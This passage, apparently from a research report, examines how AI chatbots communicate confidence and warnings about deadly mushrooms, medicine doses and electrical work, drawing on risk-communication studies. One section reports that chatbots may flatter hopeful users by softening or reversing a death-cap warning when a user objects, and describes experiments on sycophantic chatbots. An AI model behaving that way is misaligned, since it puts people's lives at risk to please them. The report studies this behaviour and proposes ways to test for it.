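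Much of the uncertainty about a dose comes from facts the system lacks, such as the strength of the medicine. A model that assumes a child's liquid medicine contains 24 mg per millilitre can repeat its calculation a hundred times, get the same volume every time, and report complete certainty. A parent whose bottle contains 50 mg per millilitre would give slightly more than double the intended dose.

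A test that always supplies the strength of the medicine can't show whether an AI system would notice that the strength was missing. A better test would include each question twice, once with the strength and once without. The system should calculate the dose in the first version and ask for the strength in the second.

### Doubt and the hopeful user

Quesma's test graded only the first reply, but a forager can argue with a warning. 3DM's *AI时代的红利？* (2026), an article on a Chinese gaming site about a notice from Shanghai fact-checkers, warns that AI systems tend to tell users what they want to hear. If a user reveals that he thinks the mushroom is safe, the AI may play down the risk or even reverse an earlier warning. 千龙网 also blames some AI mistakes on a "people-pleasing personality".

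Neither article reports a test of whether, or how often, chatbots soften warnings for hopeful users. The tendency is plausible because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people like to be agreed with. It might also make a chatbot more alarming to a parent who is already frightened about a yoghurt.

A model that changes its mind isn't always giving in, because the user may have told it something relevant. The odds that a mushroom is safe should change only if the user's remark is more likely to come from someone holding a safe mushroom than from someone holding a deadly one. Take the pale mushroom with a 6% chance of being a death cap:

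- If the user replies that he has dug up the whole base and found no sac, the chance should fall to about 0.6%, assuming that beginners miss one sac in ten.
- If he replies that he was really hoping to have it for dinner, the chance should stay at 6%, because people hope the same about death caps.
- "I've picked these for 20 years" is harder to judge. It is worth something, but less than it seems to him, since a lookalike that fooled him would lead him to say exactly the same thing.

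Researchers could test this by sending the same photograph with a neutral question and with a hopeful one, and by objecting when the model gives a warning. Warnings dropped after an objection could matter more than errors in the first reply. As an invented example, suppose a model warns about 99.9% of dangerous mushrooms but drops 5% of those warnings when the user objects. If every user objects once, about 5.1% of dangerous mushrooms end up without a warning, some 50 times as many as a test of first replies would find. A 5% loss would be easy to overlook in casual use.

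To keep the tone of the conversation from affecting the estimate, a mushroom identification app could use a second model that receives only the photographs and what the user reports about the stem, gills and spores. The app would then show that model's warning regardless of how the chat went.

### Why rare errors are hard to measure

Even an honest developer with a good model would have trouble showing that its lethal errors are rare enough. If the true rate of lethal errors is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

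(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without an error. A single error in *n* tests raises the upper limit on the rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 47,000 tests.

By this standard, Quesma's results are much less reassuring than they look. Eight of the nine models never made an error without giving any warning in 360 replies, but the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1 in 120. Quesma aimed for 20 photographs of each species, and a model that recognised the death cap in all 20 could still miss one in seven death caps. GPT-6 Astra was never wrong when it answered without asking for more evidence, but it did so only about 14 times, so its true error rate in such cases could be nearly one in five.

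Training a model to state its confidence accurately is also hard when its errors are rare. The logarithmic penalty used in this training strongly discourages a model from stating 99% confidence when it is right 80% of the time. But a model that is right 99.9% of the time and states 99.99% confidence understates its risk of error tenfold, and its average penalty rises only from 0.0079 to 0.0093.

Testing needs fewer photographs if the developer tests the model only on the dangerous species. Suppose one in 200 of the mushrooms that people photograph is a death cap, and the system calls almost all the harmless ones edible. To keep death caps below 1 in 10,000 of its "edible" verdicts, the system must miss fewer than about one death cap in 50. The developer can show that with 150 varied photographs of death caps and no misses.

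The photographs have to resemble the ones users really send. If death caps become three times as common in a wet autumn, the developer needs about 450 photographs of them. Every other deadly species needs its own set, and the risks from all the species add up. Good photographs of the rarer species are scarce, and for a few of them Quesma couldn't find even 20.

An AI system needs far less proof to call food poisonous than to call it safe. 千龙网 describes a woman in Hong Kong, surnamed Yang, who found a small, unfamiliar crab in a dish of cooked seafood. An AI tool identified it as a highly toxic species, and she threw the whole dish away, so if the tool was wrong, she lost only a meal.

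## How people read words and numbers of confidence

Readers can misunderstand a risk even when an AI system estimates it well and reports it honestly. If a chatbot uses "probably" only for answers that are right 80% of the time, one reader may take the word to mean slightly more likely than not, and another may take it as a yes. Researchers have studied such misreadings since the 1960s and have run similar experiments with AI answers in the past few years.

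### Five words on a medicine leaflet

European medicine leaflets describe the risk of side effects with some of the best-tested words for risk. In 1998 the European Commission gave each of five words a numerical range. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials in which people read a leaflet with either the word or the number and then estimated the chance of a side effect. *Risk communication in clinical trials* reports the reverse test, in which people saw a frequency and picked the word they thought fitted it.

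| Word | Official meaning | Extra risk people estimated when they read the word instead of the number | Frequency in the reverse test | People who picked the official word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 points | 1 in 5 | 56% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 35 points | 1 in 40 | 49% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 11 points | 1 in 200 | 29% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 points | 1 in 4,000 | 24% |
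| Very rare | under 0.01% | no pooled figure | 1 in 20,000 | 42% |

People greatly overestimate the risk of the rarer side effects. Among 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol, those who read "rare" put the risk at 18.0% on average, and those who read the number put it at 2.1%, according to *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*. The official ceiling for "rare" is 0.1%, so the average estimate was at least 180 times too high with the word and about 20 times too high with the number.

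Averages like these can exaggerate the typical error, because nobody can guess below zero. If 80 people in 100 answered 1% and the other 20 answered 86%, the average would be 18%. But people who read the number could guess wildly too, and their average was far lower, so most of the gap must come from the word itself.

Different groups of readers give the same word different meanings. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets* lists women, people with less education and people who have difficulty reading about health among those more likely to overestimate their risk of side effects.

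The danger of overestimating a risk depends on the question. A forager who thinks "rare" means 10% throws his mushrooms away and loses a meal, but a patient who makes the same mistake about a side effect may stop taking a drug that keeps him alive. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues combined, people who read numbers were more willing to take the medicine than people who read words.

The usual remedy is to print both the word and the number. *What has been the impact of the Traditional Herbal Registration (THR) scheme* reports that Britain's medicines regulator recommends wording such as "Common (affects less than 1 in 10 people)". Only one of the ten trials tested this combination, and there the word seemed to weaken the effect of the number. The reviewers added this analysis afterwards, so the result could easily be wrong, but it doesn't support the idea that a word makes a number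 clearer. In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues examined, most patients wanted the number, alone or with a word.

### No word is strong enough

Words for confidence have the same problem at the other end of the scale. Andreadis and colleagues found that people take "very likely" to mean 84% on average. In Duan and colleagues' table of phrases, even "definite" averages only 99%. The forager needs the chance of a deadly species to be below 1 in 10,000, so he needs a word that means more than 99.99%, and ordinary English doesn't seem to have one. If he takes "definitely edible" at its average meaning, the remaining risk is a hundred times his limit, and most people probably hear it as a plain "yes", which is worse.

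Duan and colleagues cite evidence that when a statement contains several probability words, listeners average them. A reply that a mushroom is "almost certainly edible, though possibly not" may therefore leave a reader thinking it is fairly safe.

The same team also tested whether readers could learn anything from how GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 express confidence by taking the words at their ordinary human meaning. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the words separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. They did worse than chance for GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems, so trusting the more confident answers there was worse than choosing at random. Both models are now old, but a developer could easily repeat the test on current ones.

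### "I'm not sure, but…"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether a hedge changes what people do with an AI answer. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four of the questions. For two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

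| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedge significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still gave its answer 52% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw plain answers and 35% for people with no AI. The first-person hedges prevented a little under half of the extra errors that the AI caused. The separate analysis of right and wrong AI answers was exploratory, so a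 second experiment is needed to confirm the exact figures.

The hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong, because the researchers had placed them at random. They helped mainly because the AI was wrong so often that any extra suspicion paid off. The impersonal hedge shows how this could reverse. On questions the AI got wrong, it raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, but on questions the AI got right, it lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. If *x* is the share of answers that are wrong, hedging all of them produces more correct decisions only when

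15.2 × *x* > 11.7 × (1 − *x*),

which requires *x* to be above about 43%. A system that is right 90% of the time would make its users less accurate by hedging everything. This sum counts all mistakes equally, of course, and a forager should happily discard several good mushrooms to avoid one death cap. For a patient who needs the right dose, the loss is real.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the system had hedged. Most thought it couldn't answer that particular question, as a designer would want them to. But a few thought it was avoiding blame or following a rule about medical advice, and a reader who takes "I'm not sure" for a legal formality has little reason to check anything. When the AI seemed confident, one participant "assumed [it] was correct most of the time." That assumption would be dangerous with the replies that confidently identified a death cap as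 a brittlegill.

Microsoft now suggests that designers of AI products use first-person hedges, such as "I am 60% confident that…". It also cautions that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire, and recommends that designers test them on their own users.

### "Most likely" works like "I am sure"

Small changes in a hedge can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an AI answer that opened with a particular phrase:

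| Opening | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so small gaps mean little. Still, in the last two rows, people relied on "Most likely" as often as on "I am sure", even though "most likely" means the answer could be wrong.

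"I'm not sure" had a far stronger effect here than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. One reason may be that the wording here also included "maybe", a second hedge. Another is that the medical answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment went on to give an explanation with links, which may have persuaded people to agree.

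Translation can also make a hedge weaker or stronger. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave hard geography questions to people who spoke English and one other language, 45 for each language pair. Participants saw only the opening of an AI answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.

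Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gave a 7.5% chance in English that a reader relies on a wrong answer of this kind, and 11.7% in Japanese. The model hedged more in Japanese, but readers discounted the hedges, so the extra caution didn't protect them. A literal translation of a hedge that works in English might therefore have done little to protect the man in Nara. The experiment left out Mandarin because the models produced almost no weak expressions in that language, so it can't show how Chinese foragers would respond to a hedge.

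### Long explanations and misplaced doubt

A model often has useful information about its own errors that never reaches the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read AI answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well these estimates and the models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with 50% meaning no better than chance. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78% and the readers' estimates 59% to 60%. On multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

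Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind of response gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. A mushroom app that describes the cap, gills and habitat at length may therefore seem more reliable than one that gives only a name, even if it is no more accurate.

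The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. From the existing data, they kept only the responses in which the participant had happened to see "not sure" on a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" on a medium one or "sure" on a high one. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones, so readers can use wording that reflects the model's confidence.

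However, participants' own answers did not improve. When they departed from the AI's answer, they were right only 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that the AI's answer was doubtful did not tell them the right one. The quiz probably understates how much honest wording could help a forager, who can throw the mushroom away without knowing its species. A patient deciding about tonight's tablet is closer to the quiz-taker, so a statement of doubt also needs to tell him where to get the right answer.

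Where a system expresses doubt matters as much as how it phrases it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 participants recorded moves from a puzzle in which an AI placed pieces on a board the participants couldn't see. With the AI's usual vague messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and hedged on the wrong moves, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

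But the researchers knew which moves were wrong and put the hedges on them. When they instead placed hedges according to the model's own doubt, which was barely better than chance at finding errors, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. This limits what wording can achieve in mushroom identification, because several models in Quesma's test were nearly as poor at signalling their errors. The precise descriptions are easier to copy. An app could write "I can see white gills but not the base of the stem", and a user holding the mushroom could notice a mistake.

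More detailed displays of doubt can also do harm. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with an AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marking doubt about the links between facts led people to open fewer sources and do fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the markings as a sign that someone had already done the checking.

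### "99% safe" and "1 in 100 will be poisoned"

A number can also mislead through its framing, the choice between logically equivalent descriptions that draw attention to different things. "99% safe" and "1 in 100 will be poisoned" describe the same risk, but the first sounds reassuring, while the second makes the reader picture somebody in hospital.

Stating the chance of safety instead of the chance of harm can also hide large differences in risk. A mushroom that is 99.99% safe is a hundred times less dangerous than one that is 99% safe, but the figures differ by less than one percentage point, and a hurried reader may read both as "fine". Risks of harm written as "1 in 10,000" and "1 in 100" are much harder to confuse. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reports some evidence that frequencies like these help particular readers more than percentages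 do.

An alarming frame can do just as much damage. In 1995, media reports and warning letters to British doctors stated that a newer type of contraceptive pill raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was as small as 0.014%, or about 1 extra case in 7,000 women. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Büchter and colleagues report that many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The 100% figure was true, but women couldn't weigh it without knowing how small the original risk was.

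"1 in 100" is also ambiguous unless the reader knows what the 100 are. It could be read as 1 poisoned diner among 100 sharing a dish, but if the dish contains enough death cap, all of them will be poisoned. "Of 100 mushrooms that look like this one, about 1 is poisonous" is longer but has only one sensible meaning.

People misjudge small chances of death partly because experience teaches them little about such risks. If each of a forager's meals carries a 1% chance of poisoning, which is a terrible risk, he still has about an 82% chance of eating 20 meals unharmed (0.99^20). If he does, he will naturally conclude that he knows his mushrooms. At 1 in 1,000, he has a 90% chance of eating 100 meals safely. A warning will then look wrong to him, although he would probably have the same safe record even if the warning were right.

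The severity of an outcome has the opposite effect. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, even though the two were equally common. So "possibly deadly" will probably sound likelier than "possibly upsetting to the stomach" at the same odds. This bias is useful in a mushroom warning, and it is another reason to name the worst outcome instead of a vague "risk".

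### When a wrong answer costs something

Nearly all of these experiments asked people to answer questions or rate answers, with no penalty for a wrong reply. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro added a small penalty in a series of experiments published in July 2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked 3,132 people about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI got wrong, or showed people wrong answers prepared in advance, so following the advice was nearly always a mistake.

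In the third study, some participants could win or lose money on each question and were reminded of this every time. They declined to answer 41% of the time without AI, but only 8% of the time when it was available. Participants with no money at stake declined 32% of the time without AI and 2% with it. The drop was about the same when the advice appeared automatically, as search summaries do. Participants in the second study also reported their confidence, and access to AI roughly doubled it.

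Seeing an AI answer made people much less willing to decline a quiz question. Declining is comparable to throwing away a doubtful mushroom, so this weakens the argument that a forager can simply do that. But the experiments didn't vary how confident the advice sounded, so a clear "I don't know what this is" might have had a different effect.

The money made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI for help on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and gave more correct answers when AI was available. But the second study, which gave the amount, set it at 10 cents a question, so we can't safely extrapolate to decisions where an error could damage someone's liver.

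Three Austrian experiments are closer to this report's subject. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt and used an AI to help them tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* moved the game to an artificial forest at an art festival, where 328 visitors carried tablets and made better choices when the AI gave explanations. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* compared types of explanation with 501 people and found that showing similar example pictures helped the most. These studies tested explanations instead of confidence wording, and the players knew they would not have to eat the mushrooms.

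Real danger could make people read an answer more or less carefully than quiz participants, who don't care whether it is yes or no. Fear might make a forager read every word, but he has spent a morning filling his basket and wants a yes, so he might also overlook a warning. Records of real conversations can't settle this because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users write next but rarely what they do.

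### Reading "probably edible"

Suppose a chatbot replies that a mushroom is "probably edible". A cautious reader may take this as a 60% chance and a hopeful one as 95%. Neither should eat it, because even 95% leaves a 1 in 20 chance that the mushroom is not edible. But many people won't do this sum. They will treat "probably" as they do in ordinary life, where acting on a probable answer is sensible. If the word works anything like "most likely" did in the trivia test, most readers will take it as permission to eat the mushroom.

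Some readers will also misunderstand what the doubt is about. They may think "probably" means that the species name is uncertain, that the mushroom upsets some people's stomachs, or that the company wants legal protection, without considering that the mushroom could be a death cap.

"I'm not sure what this is" should work better, because first-person doubt reduced reliance more than impersonal doubt did, and because it doesn't contain the word "edible". "It could be a death cap, which can kill you" is even better, because it includes the consequence of being wrong. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If people interpret "could be" similarly, many readers will think a 6% chance of a death cap is several times higher than it is.

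That creates an awkward choice about the number. Numbers give people a more accurate idea of a risk, but a reader who took "could be a death cap" to mean 40% may be relieved to learn that the figure is 6%. For a mushroom, the right action is the same at both figures, so the instruction should come first and the number second, for example:

> Don't eat this mushroom. I'm not sure what it is, and it could be a death cap, which can kill you. Of 100 mushrooms that look like this in a photo, roughly 6 are death caps.

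The case for using numbers is stronger with medicines. A patient deciding whether to keep taking a drug needs to know whether a dangerous side effect affects 1 patient in 10 or 1 in 10,000. The right decision may depend on the difference, and the word "rare" would mislead him badly.

Nobody seems to have tested wordings like these on people with real mushrooms, but researchers could do so safely. In France, they could recruit foragers on their way to a pharmacist who checks baskets. An app would show each forager one of two wordings, and the forager would sort their mushrooms into "keep" and "throw away" before the pharmacist looked. The pharmacist would then remove anything dangerous, so nobody would eat a mushroom based on the app alone. If one wording led 30% of people to keep a doubtful mushroom and the other led 20%, about 300 foragers per wording would usually be enough to detect the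 difference.

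## Do warnings change what people do?

Most research on warnings measures whether people notice a warning, remember it or say they would obey it, rather than what they then do. A forager can notice a warning, remember it and say they would obey it, but still cook the mushrooms instead of throwing them away.

### From noticing to complying

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) combined 243 results from 66 articles on product labels. It separates labels that ask people to cut down on or stop using a product from labels that tell them how to use it safely. Its figures are correlations, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the strongest effect possible.

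| What the label affected | Labels asking people to cut down or stop | Labels on safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgment | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Suppose half the people in an experiment see a label, and half of all participants comply. A correlation of 0.18 then means 59% of those who see the label comply, compared with 41% of those who don't. A correlation of 0.39 means roughly 70% and 30%.

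"Don't eat this mushroom" asks people to stop, while "unplug the kettle before you open the plug" tells them how to do something safely. If these figures apply here, warnings should change behaviour about twice as much for wiring and tablets as for mushrooms. They may not apply exactly, because many of the labels that ask people to stop probably concern habits such as smoking, and giving up cigarettes is harder than throwing away one basket of mushrooms.

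The table's rows come from different studies, so they don't follow one group of people from noticing a warning to acting on it. Still, the safe-use labels changed what people did more than what they thought. An experiment that measures only opinions can therefore underestimate a warning's effect on behavior as well as overestimate it.

Laboratory results may also overstate how often people heed warnings. The human-factors website Visual Expert argues that volunteers in experiments lose nothing by complying, while in ordinary life compliance takes effort or spoils the result. A volunteer who rejects a pictured mushroom doesn't give up his dinner and his morning's work, as a forager would.

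### People who already know the danger

Many people who take a risk with electricity already know it is dangerous. Professional Electrician's *NICEIC finds that almost one in three people risk safety* reports a YouGov poll of British adults for NICEIC, which certifies electricians. In the poll, 89% agreed that some domestic electrical work could be dangerous or life-threatening, and 87% agreed that a qualified electrician should do electrical work, but 30% had attempted some themselves.

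At least 19% of adults had done electrical work and agreed that it could be deadly, because 30% had done the work and only 11% didn't agree about the danger. That 19% is nearly two-thirds of those who had done the work.

Some of these people may only have changed a plug, and others may have learned about the danger afterwards, so the survey doesn't show that they all behaved recklessly. NICEIC also has an interest in persuading people to hire electricians. But a chatbot that tells these householders "electricity can kill" gives them no new information. They are more likely to need a fact they don't know, such as that a neutral wire can be live when its own circuit is off.

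### Effort, company and past success

People are less likely to follow a warning when doing so takes more time, money or effort. According to Visual Expert, this is one of the few effects that warning research has firmly established. Pulling out a plug takes a second, so a warning to do it has a good chance of working. Buying a two-pole voltage indicator before replacing a light fitting takes money and a trip to a shop, so many people will skip it even if they believe the warning.

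Offering an easy alternative can make a warning easier to follow. Visual Expert describes a library that banned phone calls but set aside a small room on each floor for making them. A chatbot that tells someone to throw away wild mushrooms could likewise suggest a recipe for shop-bought ones.

People are also more likely to follow a sign when they see others following it. Aronson and O'Leary (1982), in *The Relative Effectiveness of Models and Prompts on Energy Conservation*, put signs in university shower rooms asking people to turn off the water while they soaped themselves. A more obtrusive sign got more people to comply but caused more resentment. Compliance rose much further when an accomplice of the researchers followed the sign, and further still with two accomplices.

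The signs stood where people could act on them immediately. A chatbot can also put its warning at the right step, but it can't supply accomplices for the user to see following it. It could mention that French foragers take their baskets to pharmacists, although reading about other people's caution may be less persuasive than watching it. The people around the user can also weaken the warning by ignoring it, as when a forager's friends are already frying their share.

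Warnings are also less effective when people are familiar with a task and have done it successfully before, as with a forager who has picked the same mushrooms for 20 years. Visual Expert adds that people are much less likely to notice or follow a warning when the product has no obvious hazard. Death caps and live wires lack the visible danger of a saw, since a death cap looks edible and a live wire looks the same as a dead one.

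### When doctors click past alerts

Repeated warnings can lose their effect in two ways. In habituation, people pay less attention to a message each time they see it. In dilution, the message becomes less informative because it appears in both harmless and dangerous cases. Dilution speeds up habituation because someone who learns that most warnings are needless has a sensible reason to stop reading them.

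Hospital prescribing software is useful for studying whether warnings change behavior because it records both the warning and the response. When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact badly, an alert appears, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at another hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. It also lists earlier studies with override rates between 58% and 96%.

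Overriding an alert is often the right decision. When pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Combinations of two types of blood thinner caused about half of the alerts, so refining a single rule might have removed a large share of the interruptions. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that needless alerts can make overriding automatic, so that doctors miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

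Primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals used a system that screened out many unimportant alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts over three years, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, compared with about 10% at the other two hospitals. The researchers checked 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. Even with screening, the remaining overrides exposed patients to risks such as severe drops in blood pressure.

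This comparison was between different hospitals, not the same doctors before and after a change, so it doesn't show that fewer alerts made doctors more attentive. Removing trivial alerts would raise the overall acceptance rate even if doctors paid no more attention than before. Suppose doctors accept half of the important alerts and 5% of the trivial ones. If one alert in nine is important, they accept 10% of all alerts. If the hospital removes trivial alerts until seven in nine are important, doctors accepting each kind at the same rates would accept 40% of all alerts. A proper test would track how doctors respond to the same important alert before and after the hospital removes the trivial ones.

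The same uncertainty affects how often an AI system should warn. Suppose a share *a* of readers heed a warning that appears on every answer. A selective system puts warnings on a share *c* of the dangerous answers, and a share *b* of readers heed them. The selective system protects more people when

*c* × *b* > *a*.

If showing fewer warnings raised the share of people who heed them from 10% to 40%, the system could miss nearly three-quarters of the dangerous answers and still protect more people than if it warned on every answer. If the share rose only to 12%, the system would have to catch more than 83% of the dangerous answers. The case for fewer warnings therefore depends on how well the system detects danger and how much more often people heed the warnings that remain, and the alert studies don't measure the second.

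This trade-off mostly doesn't arise with mushrooms. A system can warn in every answer about eating wild mushrooms, because so many of those answers could involve a lethal mistake, and omit the warning from answers about shop-bought ones. Adding "consult a professional" to a soup recipe gains nothing and teaches readers to skip the place where the next warning will appear.

Chatbots have been less selective with medical questions. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* put 227 real patient questions to four models, all since replaced. More than 99% of the 908 answers had a disclaimer, a referral or both, and 97% mentioned seeing a doctor. Sharma and colleagues found far fewer disclaimers, but they used a much narrower definition.

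An ordinary referral from these models therefore gave patients almost no information about how serious their problem was. The strongest referrals were more informative, since only 4% to 10% of them, depending on the model, went to patients with low-urgency questions. A patient who sees "talk to your doctor" under every answer could still learn something from "go to hospital now", if he still reads to the end of the answer.

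### Disclaimers on AI answers

The standard disclaimer has done poorly in experiments. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases. For each case, students chose one of two diagnoses and then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other. They changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with a prominent "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning and 15.3% without it.

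These students were already sceptical of the advice, so the warning could not have reduced their reliance on it by much. The estimate is also imprecise, since the results are compatible with the warning halving the odds of switching or more than doubling them.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 603 Americans read a misleading article on economics. ChatGPT's usual disclaimer had no significant effect on readers' trust in AI or on their reliance on the article's claims. A longer passage about the errors AI makes, which people read before the article, reduced their trust, but they still relied on the false claims about as much.

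In a larger experiment on flattery, warnings again reduced trust in a chatbot without reliably changing its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Stronger banners, which warned that it might agree with people even when they were wrong, slightly reduced trust in it but didn't reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

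This should worry anyone who relies on a warning to restrain a hopeful forager, who may well accept that chatbots flatter people in general and still believe that this one is right about his mushrooms. However, the experiment measured what people intended to do about a quarrel, and its results don't rule out a small effect of the stronger banners.

More detailed warnings can reduce people's trust in AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults saw either the usual disclaimer or a series of cards about AI risks. Each card gave an example of a bad health answer and explained what was wrong with it. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about general risks.

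The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use AI, and the researchers didn't test whether people made better decisions. Participants also had to stay on each card for five seconds and then answer questions about it, which few people with a headache would tolerate before every reply.

Some disclaimers reduce reliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, received AI advice and could then change their answers. A disclaimer and two other interventions reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the advice. This limitation matters more for patients than for foragers. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns* cites an experiment by Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

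Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study it helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. A mushroom app could display the warning, "This app often misses death caps when the photo doesn't show the base of the stem." The user can then check whether the photo shows the base.

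### When a warning raises trust

A disclaimer can also make a system seem more trustworthy. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found in a small survey that some people took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty. One respondent reported more confidence in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The position of the disclaimer did not significantly affect how much people thought it had influenced them.

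This is weak evidence because the survey had only 52 respondents and its measure of influence seems unreliable. Even people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, while those who had seen one rated it at 3.23 to 3.40, depending on its position.

An interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reacted similarly to a low-confidence label, taking it to mean "we want to let you at least know we're trying." In the same project's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels had small effects on how people judged an answer, and those effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. A forager usually learns that only after eating, so his first impression matters more than it did in the experiment.

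Labels can also reduce trust in correct answers. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people science texts with and without a label disclosing that AI had written them. People found correct texts less credible when they were labelled. If people react to medical advice in the same way, an AI label could discourage a patient from following a correct instruction to go to hospital.

### "This looks edible, but do not eat it"

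Chatbots often give a wrong name along with a warning, as they did in nearly all their misidentifications in Quesma's open-ended test. The danger of such replies depends on whether people act on the name or the warning, as the Doubao user's poisoning shows.

No study seems to have tested this directly. The 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list and the newer experiments on disclaimers never pair a verdict with an instruction not to act on it.

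The closest evidence is mildly encouraging. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an AI. They relied less on its wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A forager who notices that a reply says both "edible" and "do not eat" might likewise distrust the whole reply.

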